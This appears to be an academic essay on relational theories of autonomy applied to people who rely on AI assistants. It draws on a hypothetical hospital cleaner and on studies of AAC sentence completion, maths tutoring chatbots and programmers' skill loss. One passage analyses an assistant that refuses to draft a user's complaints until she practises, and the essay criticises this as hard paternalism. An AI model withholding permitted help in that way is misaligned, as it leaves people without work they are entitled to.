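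Anderson and Honneth consider self-trust especially important for self-governance, because deliberation requires a person to interpret herself. She has to work out which of her desires count as reasons, which feelings to heed, and what to do when her roles conflict. If she does not trust what she feels, she has little basis for these decisions. The terms are not standard, however. Formosa uses "self-trust" for trust that one can do what one sets out to do, and "self-love" for the belief that one's ends are worthwhile, which is close to what Anderson and Honneth call self-esteem. A survey of assistant users' self-trust could therefore be measuring confidence in their judgement or in their abilities.

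More self-regard is not always better. Mackenzie notes that nearly everyone sometimes doubts the worth of her commitments, and that someone who never did might be insufferable. She requires only "appropriate" attitudes and leaves open how to distinguish these from misplaced ones. This makes an assistant's encouragement hard to judge, since it might correct Denise's unfair doubts or inflate her confidence beyond her abilities. Reminding her that she had twice noticed a patient getting worse before the staff did would be better justified, because it gives her evidence about her judgement. Offering to check every message she sends might weaken her self-trust, until she doesn't feel safe relying on any judgement without a second opinion.

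### Recognition, and what follows when others deny it

Social recognition, unlike the other two conditions of self-authorization, depends on other people. A person has it if others regard and treat her as entitled to run her own life. They can grant or refuse it in her personal relationships, at work and in other institutions, and in her role as a citizen. Mackenzie again draws on Anderson and Honneth, who hold that autonomy exists only within practices of mutual recognition.

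Her 2008 article describes a woman who lost recognition over a single decision. Ms B., aged 43, had run a hospital's social work department before a malformation of blood vessels in her spinal cord left her paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator. She asked the hospital to switch it off, in line with an earlier living will. Three psychiatrists found her competent, but two of them then amended their reports, and the hospital kept the ventilator running and prescribed antidepressants. Two months later, one of the psychiatrists reassessed her and again found her competent. Seven months after that, at a High Court hearing in 2002, the hospital trust still disputed her competence. The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, ruled for Ms B. and found that the real conflict was between her values and those of some of the staff.

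Ms B. could reason, knew what she valued, and defended her decision clearly under questioning. But the hospital did not recognize that the decision was hers, so she was not free to act on it. She reported feeling that her rights were being eroded, and added that it was not in her character to accept this.

Many people would find such resistance hard to keep up. Mackenzie argues that self-respect, self-trust and self-esteem typically depend on how others treat a person. If others refuse to take her seriously for long enough, she may stop taking herself seriously. Mackenzie's example is an employee whose boss and colleagues constantly subject her to sexist and racist abuse. Unless she is extraordinarily resilient, her regard for herself will suffer. She is then less likely to defend her reasons, since she no longer thinks they deserve to be heard.

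Penczek extends the argument from self-authorization to self-governance. He argues that a long refusal to recognize a person as autonomous can damage her practical identity and skills, and so reduce her capacity for autonomy. The rest of the account suggests how. A person who distrusts her feelings will interpret them badly, one who is never asked for her opinion gets little practice in forming opinions, and one who has come to believe that decisions are for other people may stop imagining alternatives. These effects are plausible, but neither Mackenzie nor Penczek offers measurements of them, and the case of Ms B. shows that they are not inevitable. In 2008 Mackenzie claimed that the right self-regarding attitudes can survive only in relations of recognition. In her 2014 chapter she wrote "typically" instead and allowed for heroic exceptions.

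The process could also reinforce itself, since others may take a person's declining skills as a reason to overrule her. Mackenzie rejects this reason, arguing that if social relations have impaired someone's capacities, the proper response is to reform those relations and support the person, not to take over her decisions. Her argument rests on the only element of her account that does not vary by degree, which is that every person deserves respect as a moral equal, however fully she meets the seven conditions.

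Using an assistant could lead others to take a person more or less seriously. If Denise's manager has never answered her complaints, an assistant could help her write one in the form the hospital's procedure requires, and the manager might start to treat her as someone who has to be answered. But an admissions tutor who suspects that a machine wrote her application may stop treating the reasons in it as hers, even if Denise thought of them all.

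### Degrees, contexts and levels

Mackenzie's seven conditions are matters of degree, and they are neither individually necessary nor jointly sufficient for autonomy. How much each one matters, and how much of it is enough, depends on why someone is assessing autonomy. For democratic citizenship, Mackenzie suggests high thresholds for freedom and opportunity and quite low ones for self-governance, since citizens should not lose their rights for reasoning badly. A doctor assessing whether a patient can consent to surgery should concentrate on whether she is competent, whether her values are her own, and whether she can answer for her decision. Mackenzie adds that the doctor should still consider the patient's freedom and opportunities, because people with little freedom or few opportunities are easier to exploit.

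According to Penczek, Mackenzie also lets strength on one condition partly compensate for weakness on another. He thinks she regards shortfalls in self-governance as the hardest to make up. He also reports that, on her view, poor external conditions, such as little freedom or recognition, should never be the sole ground for denying that someone is autonomous. The 2014 chapter refers to degrees, thresholds and salience, but compensation is largely Penczek's interpretation. It does not fit easily with thresholds. If consent requires a minimum level of competence, no amount of freedom or self-respect can replace what is missing. The two ideas are compatible only if compensation operates above the minimum or the minimum can move, and in either case someone has to decide how much each condition counts.

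Assessments also differ in scope. Mackenzie distinguishes local autonomy, which concerns a single decision, programmatic autonomy, which covers a domain of life such as work or family, and global autonomy, which concerns a person's life as a whole. Someone may direct her own work but submit to domination at home. An addict whose autonomy over his life is badly impaired may still be able to decide whether to accept a particular treatment. Penczek points out that assessors can therefore reach quite different verdicts on the same person at the same moment. Medical ethicists usually assess single decisions, whereas feminist bioethicists tend to hold that a decision makes sense only in light of the person's wider autonomy. This wider view is also useful for assessing the use of AI assistants. Having an assistant draft one difficult email may help Denise say what she wants, but the effect of having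 it draft every email would show only across her work.

The flexibility of Mackenzie's account protects it from many counterexamples, including some behind the charge of perfectionism, which is the charge that an account builds a favoured way of life into the definition of autonomy. It also raises the question of what unites the dimensions. To the suggestion that a single idea must underlie them, Mackenzie replies that many social concepts have no tidy boundaries and that philosophers should expect none here. She also thinks people should keep the word "autonomy" rather than replace it with the three narrower terms, because it has a role in many social practices. This is a reasonable account of how people use the concept, but without an underlying idea, it is hard to tell whether the list is complete.

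### Decisions that do not fit the person

Penczek argues that the list is incomplete because a person can have every ability on it and fail to use those abilities on a given occasion. He takes the distinction from Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's work on informed consent. Someone who can decide in line with her practical identity may still make a particular decision that is not in line with it. Suppose Denise has the grant, the skills, the self-respect and her family's support. Late one evening, tired of thinking about it, she accepts a supervisor's job because the form is in front of her and she wants the matter closed. She meets all seven conditions, but she has not used her abilities in making this decision.

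Mackenzie could reply that authenticity seems to cover choices as well as character, since she describes it as a matter of what makes "a choice, value, commitment, or reason" one's own. But her standard for authenticity is non-alienation, and that doesn't detect the problem. Denise knows that she ends arguments too quickly when she is tired. She has always done it and even finds it funny, so she is not alienated from the motive, even though the decision goes against what she cares about most. The gap is therefore real, and Penczek finds it even stranger because Mackenzie's own definition of self-governance mentions choices that express or cohere with a person's identity.

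To fix this, he adds a condition to self-governance that a particular decision must be consistent with the person's practical identity, or at least not contradict it. The weaker wording is better, since most everyday decisions, such as which bus to catch, express nothing about a person's identity.

Even the weaker wording is too strict for people whose commitments conflict, and Mackenzie thinks that some conflict is unavoidable. Denise wants to be a nurse and also wants to be at home when her children come in from school, so any decision contradicts part of her identity. In Ms B.'s case, a rule against any decision in tension with another attitude would have strengthened the hospital's case. At one point she expressed relief that the ventilator was still on and agreed to consider rehabilitation, which the hospital's lawyers presented as ambivalence and a sign that she was not competent. She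 explained that she had agreed only because the hospital had ruled out the course she preferred, and that she was relieved to put off saying goodbye to her family and friends. The condition should instead concern the person's commitments taken together.

It must also leave room for people to change. A woman who leaves the church she grew up in contradicts her current identity, but this may be the most autonomous decision she ever makes. Mackenzie values imaginative skills partly because they let people remake themselves. So a contradiction should not count against a decision if the person is revising her identity, though at the time a revision can look like a lapse. The accountability condition helps to tell them apart. The woman leaving her church can probably explain what she no longer believes, but Denise, if asked about the supervisor's job, can say only that she wanted to be finished.

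The repair has a more serious weakness where an assistant is involved. Suppose Denise's assistant has a long record of her conversations, picks the nursing course that suits her best, completes the application and asks her to confirm. She taps the button without reading it. She passes the repaired list because the decision fits her identity well and she has all the necessary skills, but she used none of those skills. Penczek holds that an autonomous decision requires a person to use her abilities, but his new condition checks only whether the outcome matches her identity, and an assistant could supply the match. Her final tap is not enough to show that she decided autonomously. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on whether users can change a direction they gave a language model earlier, notes that keeping the final choice over an AI-generated product does not by itself establish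 control over the action it carries out.

The condition should therefore also require that the decision fits because the person exercised her own judgement. Someone who has thought about which purchases to leave to an assistant has exercised her judgement over that domain, and she need not do it again for each order of washing powder. But one general permission is not enough for a change of career.

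Penczek's criticism of authenticity also weakens his own proposal. He argues that unconscious parts of the mind escape critical reflection and can distort its results, so reflection is an unreliable way to tell whether a person's identity is coherent. It must then be just as unreliable for telling whether a decision agrees with that identity. Penczek could answer that a decision may agree with a person's identity even if no one can verify it. That is true, but the condition would then help little in assessing particular decisions, which was its purpose. Assessors would have to rely more on outside evidence, such as what the person did before and after the decision.

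Agreement with one's identity also matters less when the identity itself is the problem, as with the deferential wife, whose decisions nearly all agree with her identity. The new condition can therefore only work alongside the others, and the problem in her case would have to appear under self-respect.

Penczek also recommends that, when judging a single decision, we always give great weight to the person's freedom, opportunities and recognition at the moment she decides. Doing so would reveal coercion, deception and manipulation even if her reasoning was good. Suppose the hospital, short of cleaners, had configured Denise's assistant to leave out the deadline for the training grant. She weighs the facts she has, decides to stay where she is for another year, and can defend the decision to anyone who asks. Her employer has interfered with the decision even though it fits her commitments and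 she reached it by her own reasoning.

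## Accounts that narrow autonomy or divide it differently

On Mackenzie's account, the hospital reduced Denise's autonomy when it hid the grant deadline from her. Many philosophers would agree that the hospital wronged her and deprived her of an opportunity, but would deny that opportunities are part of autonomy. Others accept that autonomy has several parts but divide it differently. Where a theorist draws these boundaries affects whether she thinks a user who loses a skill or some self-respect through relying on an assistant has lost autonomy or some other good, and this bears on who may step in.

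### Freedom and self-respect as separate goods

A theorist can value freedom, opportunity and self-respect without making them part of autonomy. She can treat them as separate goods, as Christman does when he puts social conditions under justice, or as causes of autonomy. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, describes causal accounts as covering both the development and the continuing exercise of autonomy, so a causal theorist can think that other people still matter to autonomy after childhood. But on a causal account, if Denise's manager ridicules her and she thinks as clearly as ever, he harms other things, such as her happiness at work, and not her autonomy.

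Garnett defines autonomy as resistance to other people's wills and treats having a rich set of options as part of freedom, a separate good. He holds that one person can try to control another by interfering with her options, for instance through a serious threat, or with her preferences. A threat subjects her to the other person's will if she could not reasonably refuse, and interference with her preferences does so if she would not have endorsed it had she known about it. A smoker who hires a hypnotist to help him quit is not subjected to her will unless she also plants a desire to buy her book.

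Garnett calls the things that protect a person from control, such as legal status and critical reflection, "autonomy traits". He compares them to opiates and barbiturates, which are different substances but are both sedatives because they cause drowsiness. No single trait is necessary, and some are unattractive, such as certain forms of arrogance. Garnett can therefore explain with a single idea why such different things appear on lists of conditions for autonomy, which Mackenzie does not try to do. But his account leaves out losses that make nobody else more powerful. If Denise gets out of practice at working out what she feels, her autonomy falls only if she also becomes easier to control. Garnett also limits the account to people's lives as a whole, so it cannot settle whether a patient has consented autonomously to an operation.

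### Capable people who choose illiberal lives

Christman objects that making social conditions part of autonomy can exclude people who reason well and choose a life that liberals dislike. Suppose Ruth, an educated woman, has lived outside the strict religious community she was born into, thought hard about leaving it for good, and decided to stay and obey her husband. Natalie Stoljar has argued that an autonomous person must be able to flout oppressive norms without loss. Ruth would lose most of her family and friends if she flouted them, so she fails Stoljar's test even though there is nothing wrong with her thinking.

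According to *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (Khader 2020), Christman argued in 2004 that some theorists start with a picture of an autonomous life, infer which options it requires, and must then discount the choices of anyone who wants the "wrong" kind of life. He later added that such theories promote disrespect for oppressed people's choices. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* describes a practical case, in which some Western feminists have attributed the choices of "third world" women to false consciousness or adaptive preferences. It asks whether relational autonomy can be a universal ideal if it does not also fit religious women.

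Mackenzie suggests that her three dimensions could resolve disputes of this kind. She can say that Ruth governs herself well, since she chose by her own values and with good judgement, but has little self-determination, because she would lose so much by leaving. The criticism is of Ruth's circumstances, and her choice still counts as her own. This answers most of Christman's objection.

Self-authorization is harder to defend against him, because it requires Ruth to regard herself as the moral equal of others, and her community may teach that she is not. Mackenzie cannot be neutral on this, because her chapter in Veltman and Piper's collection commits relational autonomy to "normative individualism", the view that the rights and welfare of individuals limit what groups may claim. But the requirement is less demanding than it looks. A woman who believes that wives should obey their husbands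 may still think that it is up to her whether to hold that belief, and may defend it when someone challenges her. She clearly fails the condition only if she thinks the question is not hers to ask, and in that case a liberal can comfortably say that she is missing something.

### Khader's case against relational autonomy

Serene Khader, a feminist philosopher, doubts that intuitions about cases can settle the matter, because feminists' intuitions differ. Some see a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement as a model of autonomy, while others see her as a central example of its loss, since she has to struggle for what other people already have. Khader therefore asks what feminists need the concept of autonomy for, and answers that it should describe a character worth having and limit paternalism. She argues that accounts that make decent social conditions part of autonomy, including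 Mackenzie's, do both badly in an unjust world.

Her main example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour. If Lydia straightens her hair, dresses expensively and never seems aggressive, she will get better cases and quicker promotion, but she may strengthen the expectation that women like her should do these things. If she refuses, her career will suffer. If an account defines the social conditions of autonomy as more of whatever her society already rewards, following it as advice means complying. If it defines them as the conditions of a fair society, following it means acting as though she already had those conditions and accepting the penalties. An account that offers no advice fails as a character ideal.

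Mackenzie can reply that freedom and opportunity describe a person's circumstances and are not meant to guide her behavior. Any guidance would come from the skills of self-governance, such as imagining other ways of living. Khader cites that skill, along with taking one's own dissatisfaction seriously, as a reason for feminists to value an autonomous character. She still thinks that dividing autonomy into axes does not solve the problem, but this is true only if every axis has to work as a character ideal.

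Khader's argument about paternalism is more serious. Autonomous people are entitled to make their own decisions about their lives. If autonomy consists partly in living under decent social conditions, then oppressed people have less of it by definition, however well they think, and so seem to have a weaker claim to decide for themselves than their oppressors do. Khader thinks this danger is real. She quotes a book on autonomy in plural societies, whose editors report that some people infer from relational theories that women's "illiberal" choices deserve no respect. Oshana accepts that strong paternalism is sometimes necessary to preserve a competent person's autonomy. Humphries notes in *Defending Relational Autonomy* (2025) that accounts like Oshana's are often thought especially vulnerable on this point.

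Oshana replies that social conditions, not a concept of autonomy, diminish people's autonomy. Khader answers that theorists have some choice between reasonable conceptions, and that making domination look justified counts against a conception. She adds that promoting only opportunities does not avoid the problem, because force is sometimes the best way to provide them. Compulsory vaccination, for example, gives people the opportunity not to catch rubella. Clare Chambers has similarly argued for banning breast implants, so that women would have the opportunity not to be expected to have large breasts.

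Khader also thinks these accounts hide the losses such policies cause. Lydia may have come to enjoy her beauty routine and agreeable manner. If autonomy includes both new opportunities and the ability to live by her own values, a reformer can tell her she has gained autonomy overall even though she has lost something she cares about.

Mackenzie has replied to an earlier version of this criticism that a person's right not to be coerced rests on her rationality, not her autonomy. Khader answers that liberals usually object to coercion because it interferes with people's autonomy, so Mackenzie needs another explanation of what is wrong with it. Mackenzie has also argued that separating the three dimensions lets reformers find out what people lack and change that without overriding their wills. Khader answers that separating the dimensions does not show how to weigh them. If self-governance always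 outweighs self-determination when someone's will is at stake, self-governance looks like the real core of autonomy. And if "lack of opportunity" already describes Lydia's problem, calling it a lack of autonomy seems to add nothing.

One of Khader's counterexamples does not work against Mackenzie. In it, a girl who has been kept out of an advanced maths class by sexism ends up in the class because she mistakes the room number. Khader claims that mixed accounts have to say the girl is exercising her autonomy. But on Mackenzie's account, she has only gained an opportunity and has not yet chosen anything.

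The objection about weights is correct, since the three dimensions include no rule for which should prevail, but Mackenzie's best reply is to base the right to decide on something that does not vary with oppression. She already holds that every person deserves respect as a moral equal, however fully she meets the seven conditions. Lydia's right to run her life would then be as strong as her employer's, and the seven conditions would show what others owe her. A drawback of this reply is that a person's degree of autonomy would no longer be what limits paternalism. A policymaker who reads that a group has "diminished autonomy" may also miss the distinction between having less autonomy and having a weaker right to decide, so anyone who uses Mackenzie's terms in public should name the missing condition.

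### Whether autonomy requires accountability

The Irish philosopher Brian O'Connor objects to another of Mackenzie's conditions, accountability. One argument for his view is that many people live by values they have no wish to defend. A man who spends his weekends fishing, turns down promotions and shrugs when his relatives ask why seems to be running his own life. Requiring him to be ready to give reasons applies the standards of a courtroom or a seminar to his private life, and it favours articulate people.

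Part of the answer is that the condition does not require a person to persuade anyone. On Andrea Westlund's view, the demand for reasons comes from within a person as well as from others. The fisherman's "because I like it" is a thin reason, but it is his own, whereas the deferential wife, on Westlund's account, would fall back on her husband's reasons. If the condition asks only that a person not pass the question on to someone else, it does not penalise people who are shy or inarticulate.

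Even so, O'Connor may be right that accountability is not strictly necessary for autonomy. Mackenzie does not claim that it is, since she treats none of her seven conditions as strictly necessary. The chapter *Answerability*, which also defends the view that social conditions are part of autonomy, concludes that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but is not enough for autonomy. Mackenzie can therefore treat accountability as useful evidence of autonomy in most cases. It matters most when a person's reasons might belong to someone else, as when she has relied heavily on an adviser, and it matters little for how a man spends his weekends.

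### Other ways of dividing autonomy

Some theorists agree with Mackenzie that autonomy has several parts but locate them all within the person. Suzy Killmister's later theory has four dimensions, which are roughly self-definition (the commitments by which a person defines herself), self-unification (whether her intentions fit those commitments), self-realisation (whether she carries out her intentions) and self-constitution (how far she has shaped the commitments herself). All four fall broadly within what Mackenzie calls self-governance. In her earlier paper, Killmister argued that a person's disposition to claim authority for her actions, which Westlund and Paul Benson emphasise, may be a useful sign of autonomy but is not what autonomy consists in. Her theory seems better than Mackenzie's list for detecting what went wrong when Denise took the supervisor's job to get the matter over with,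 since Denise's intention did not fit her commitments.

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, also consider only self-governance, but for a limited purpose. They describe it as the core that different theories share, and say that AI may affect other dimensions of autonomy too. They study people who use AI to help make decisions, such as doctors and financial advisers, and assess autonomy in one domain at a time. Within a domain, autonomy consists of skilled competence and the authentic formation of values.

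Buijsman and colleagues include metacognition in competence, meaning a person's ability to monitor her own thinking and notice when she may be going wrong. A radiologist can see that a patient has stopped holding his breath and pause the scan. An AI system often gives no such sign that it is about to fail, so the doctor using it cannot tell when to rely on it and when to check. Even if her medical knowledge is intact, she has lost some control over whether her decisions achieve what she wants. Her skills and confidence may also fade over time. Buijsman and colleagues class a loss of confidence in one's own judgement as a loss of competence, whereas Mackenzie would class it as a loss of self-trust.

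The authenticity part concerns whether working with a system changes what a person values in her work without her noticing. The three philosophers do not think every loss of domain-specific autonomy matters. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may be better off if she writes better code with an assistant, because her autonomy in pursuing larger goals may increase. They worry much more about people losing control over their decisions and values.

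Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) propose a broader account in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*. They divide autonomy into five aspects: the capacities for self-determination, the duties those capacities impose on others, the respect a person actually receives, her self-respect, and the exercise of her capacities. A sixth aspect, resources such as money, laws, culture and information, is a precondition for autonomy. Because the account includes exercise, a capable and respected woman still lacks part of autonomy if she lives by blind obedience or, as Kant held, by whim. Denise's tap on the confirmation button would also fall short in this respect, because she exercised none of her judgement.

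Laitinen and Sahlgren base the right to respect on capacities, including ones that other people have prevented from developing. If only people who lead autonomous lives had the right, nobody could object on grounds of autonomy to an upbringing that stopped a girl from ever leading one. They also hold that everyone with sufficient capacity has the full right, and that people with less have a right to take part in governing their own lives. This helps answer Khader, because a person above the threshold does not lose the right by being poor or despised. It is less clear why they count other people's duties as an aspect of autonomy. A duty exists even if everyone ignores it, so it cannot distinguish a person with much autonomy from one with little.

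Formosa writes about social robots, which hold conversations and respond to people's emotions. He rejects the common assumption that whenever a person hands a decision to a machine, the machine gains autonomy and the person loses it. A robot could lead a person to more valuable ends, better skills or more authentic choices, or to the opposite. It could also make her autonomy more vulnerable or treat it with disrespect. Vulnerability is a useful addition to Mackenzie's list, because a user might be as capable and confident as ever but depend on a machine that its maker could alter at any time. Formosa also distinguishes robots that wait for a person's decision, robots that act unless she objects, and robots that give her no say. This distinction identifies who makes the final decision, but not whether the person thought about it.

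Hofmann (2026), in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, starts from the common view in medical ethics that an autonomous decision requires understanding, competence and voluntariness. Voluntariness covers much of Mackenzie's freedom condition. In one of his examples, a town's residents can get public benefits only through an AI scheduling system, so they have to accept conditions they object to. He also looks at how AI could damage agency, authenticity and relational autonomy, which he treats as three rival conceptions of autonomy and Mackenzie would call partial views of a single concept.

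Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, addresses the different question of what people need in order to do well. It names three needs: autonomy, which is met when a person acts willingly, without feeling pressured; competence, the feeling of being effective; and relatedness, the feeling of being connected to others. A loss of skill would therefore affect competence and might leave autonomy untouched. The theory also relies on people's experience, which can mislead them. Denise would have felt entirely free when she decided to wait another year, because she did not know about the deadline. Hill's deferential wife could truthfully report that all three needs were met. For this reason, Laitinen and Sahlgren separate autonomy from the sense of autonomy, though they think designers should support both.

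The table compares these accounts with Mackenzie's seven conditions. Accounts often move a condition outside autonomy without denying that it matters.

| Account | Conditions kept | Conditions dropped or moved outside | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garnett | Freedom, as resistance to other people's wills | Opportunity becomes part of freedom; competence, self-regard and recognition become sources of resistance; authenticity and accountability drop out | Protection against control that nobody is yet attempting |
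| Killmister's four dimensions | Competence, authenticity | The other five, as separate conditions | Fit between intentions and commitments |
| Buijsman and colleagues | Competence, authenticity | The other five, set aside for their purpose | Metacognition; assessment by domain |
| Laitinen and Sahlgren | Competence, authenticity, self-evaluative attitudes, recognition; freedom, as part of respect | Opportunity becomes mostly a precondition; accountability drops out | Duties of others; exercise |
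| Formosa | Freedom, opportunity, competence, authenticity; self-evaluative attitudes, as competencies | Recognition becomes a support for self-regard; accountability drops out | Vulnerability; respect as a moral principle |
| Hofmann | Competence; freedom, as voluntariness | Authenticity and social relations belong to separate conceptions; the rest drop out | Understanding as a separate condition |
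| Self-determination theory | Authenticity, as felt willingness; competence, as a separate need | The other five, though surroundings can support or frustrate the needs | Relatedness |

Accountability is the condition these accounts most often leave out. Nearly all of them keep competence in some form, though for Garnett it is a source of autonomy and in self-determination theory it is a separate need.

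### What turns on the choice

Suppose Denise lets her assistant write every message to her manager for a year. By the end, she finds it hard to put a complaint into words herself, and she has started to think that cleaners shouldn't complain. She has lost a skill and some self-respect. Mackenzie would count both as losses of autonomy, on different dimensions, while Formosa would count both as losses of competence. For Garnett, they matter to her autonomy if her manager can now push her around more easily, which seems likely. On Christman's theory, neither is a loss of autonomy unless it impairs her ability to reflect on what moves her or leaves her with motives that she would disown. A psychologist using self-determination theory might find that she feels less competent but just as autonomous.

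All of these theorists could agree that Denise is worse off. Whether she has lost autonomy matters because autonomy is both a good that people try to promote and a reason not to interfere with their choices. If her losses are losses of autonomy, a developer who stops the assistant from drafting her messages can claim to be protecting her autonomy while refusing her request. If they are losses of some other good, the developer has to admit to limiting her choices for her own benefit and justify it. Khader prefers narrow accounts partly because they make it clear when someone's choices are being limited in this way.

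A narrow account carries the opposite risk, that the developer might say he has nothing to answer for because Denise chose to use the assistant and nobody deceived her. Her consent bears on whether he may override her, but it does not settle whether he built a product that wears down its users' confidence. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that an AI system cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone, because it is not a moral agent. There are still norms about how such a system ought to be, and the people responsible for it, such as its designers and users, have a duty to make it that way. The developer can therefore have a duty to change the assistant without having to show that Denise is unfit to decide.

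How he changes it matters too. Khader uses "hard paternalism" for measures that attach heavy burdens to what a person has chosen. If the assistant asked Denise to say in a sentence what she wanted before it started a draft, and she could turn the question off, the burden would be small. Buijsman and colleagues recommend frictions of roughly this kind to protect people's values. If the assistant refused to draft more complaints until she had practised writing her own, she might miss the deadline for a grievance. Such a refusal would be hard paternalism, and on Khader's view it would need a much better justification than the claim that Denise is less autonomous than she used to be.

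Other people have different duties. The manager can restore some of Denise's standing by answering her complaints, which would not be paternalistic. Her husband may tell her that she used to write good letters, but he may not delete the assistant from her phone. A government might have a reason to act that they lack, because some opportunities depend on what everyone does. If every other applicant for a nursing course sends a polished machine-written statement, Denise may have no real opportunity to write her own, and a rule requiring handwritten statements might restore it. Chambers's argument for banning implants has the same structure. Following Khader's reply to Chambers, one could object that the rule would also disadvantage applicants who write poorly and need the help, and that a government should ask them before deciding that it had increased their autonomy.

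## When an assistant widens options but weakens skills or values

Researchers have begun to study real people in a position like Denise's, who can do more with an assistant than before but sometimes less without it. If the same person gains opportunities but loses some of the competence or authenticity she needs to live by her own values, her self-determination increases while her self-governance declines. The gains are easiest to see among people who cannot speak, because an assistant can let them join a conversation they could otherwise only watch.

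### Speaking through an assistant

People with speech disabilities often use augmentative and alternative communication, or AAC, which includes devices and apps that display or speak what the user types. Users typically compose 12 to 18 words a minute, while other people speak 125 to 185. By the time a user has typed a joke, the conversation has often moved on. In Mackenzie's terms, she lacks opportunity. Nobody forbids her to join in, and she may have plenty to say, but she seldom gets to say it in time. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026), a paper on AI-generated voices for such devices, defines agency in conversation as taking part on time, keeping authorship and remaining recognizable as oneself. An assistant that finishes the user's sentences helps her take part on time, but it may reduce her authorship.

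Tobias Weinberg, a Cornell Tech researcher who has relied on AAC for over a decade, tried this on himself (*I, Robot?*, Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela et al., 2025). For seven months, an app stored everything he typed in face-to-face conversation, 19,764 messages in all. The team removed 269 for offensive language and used the rest to train GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, to complete his sentences as he would. He then used an app with this model as his main way of talking for three months and kept a diary.

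He accepted suggestions in only 153 of his 6,564 messages, and usually took a single word. He averaged 41.7 words a minute when he accepted a suggestion and 31.4 when he didn't. The speeds varied widely, and he chose when to accept, so some of the difference may come from messages that were easy to complete anyway. The diary is better evidence of what he gained. At one work meeting, he took 74 words from the model and explained his research more smoothly than usual. Talking to a Venezuelan he had just met, he typed only 8 words of a 25-word message, and the model's suggestions switched between Spanish and English as he did.

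The diary also records losses. When he was describing another study, the model suggested a clause about how the researchers had analysed the responses, and he accepted it because it was accurate, though he had not planned to say it. Over time he noticed that the suggestions steered him towards familiar topics and vocabulary. They also mentioned his religious background when he was introducing himself to academics. People read his screen as he types, so they sometimes mistook a suggestion for his own words before he had accepted it. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." He wrote nearly 98% of his messages without accepting any suggestion, so the friend was mostly doubting words that were entirely his.

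Even before the model existed, Weinberg swore less, gossiped less and avoided dark jokes because he knew that the app stored his words. Once he went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour without leaving a record. Mackenzie would class this as a loss of freedom, so the project narrowed his self-determination in one respect to widen it in another.

An earlier study, *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2024), examined how much authorship AAC users will give up for speed. The researchers interviewed seven users, then asked five to try four joke-writing interfaces in staged conversations. One, Full-auto, wrote a joke from the last few sentences of the conversation without the user's guidance. Another let the user choose which remarks and keywords to joke about. Participants thought this one matched their intentions better, but two liked Full-auto best because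 it was simple. One of those two said of its jokes, "It matched my intentions and also influenced it." Another participant asked Full-auto for new jokes at least 24 times, used three of them after editing, and otherwise typed their own.

Weinberg and his co-authors conclude that users will trade agency for speed when timing is critical, whereas users in earlier studies, who were not under time pressure, were reluctant to. This conclusion is tentative, because it rests on five people in role-played conversations. Users also give up less than it suggests, because without the AI's suggestion they might not make a joke at all, and an edited suggestion expresses more of them than silence does. How much they give up depends on what they are saying. When a researcher asked one participant for her opinion of pineapple on pizza, she let Full-auto answer, and it produced a quip in favour. If the quip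 was not her real opinion, little harm was done. The same shortcut in a medical consultation or a quarrel with her sister could commit her to something she doesn't believe.

### Learning with an assistant

For most users, an assistant replaces something they could do or could learn to do. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) describes the best-known experiment on this, which took place in a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

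The researchers had some students practise without AI, some with a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, and some with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but did 17% worse on a later test. Students with the tutoring version solved 127% more practice problems correctly and did as well on the test as those who had practised without AI. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), suggests that students tried to use the plain chatbot as a "crutch".

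Skill did not suffer when the software withheld answers, but it did not improve either, even though the tutored students had done more than twice as well during practice. A student's performance with an assistant is weak evidence of what she can do alone, and the students seem not to have realised this. Knowledge at Wharton, a Wharton business school publication, reports that those who used AI, including high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned.

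Working programmers show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who regularly programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could ask a GPT-4o assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

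The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 0.74 standard deviations. Shen and Tamkin report this as a 17% difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with the assistant and 67% without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The time difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but everyone with the assistant finished both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without it did not.

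Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users into six patterns.

| What participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
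| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who used the assistant to understand the code did about as well as those who had no assistant, or better. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or better at programming, so the table cannot show that people who delegate would learn more by asking questions. Access to the assistant was randomly assigned, so the study does show that having it reduced learning on average in this setting.

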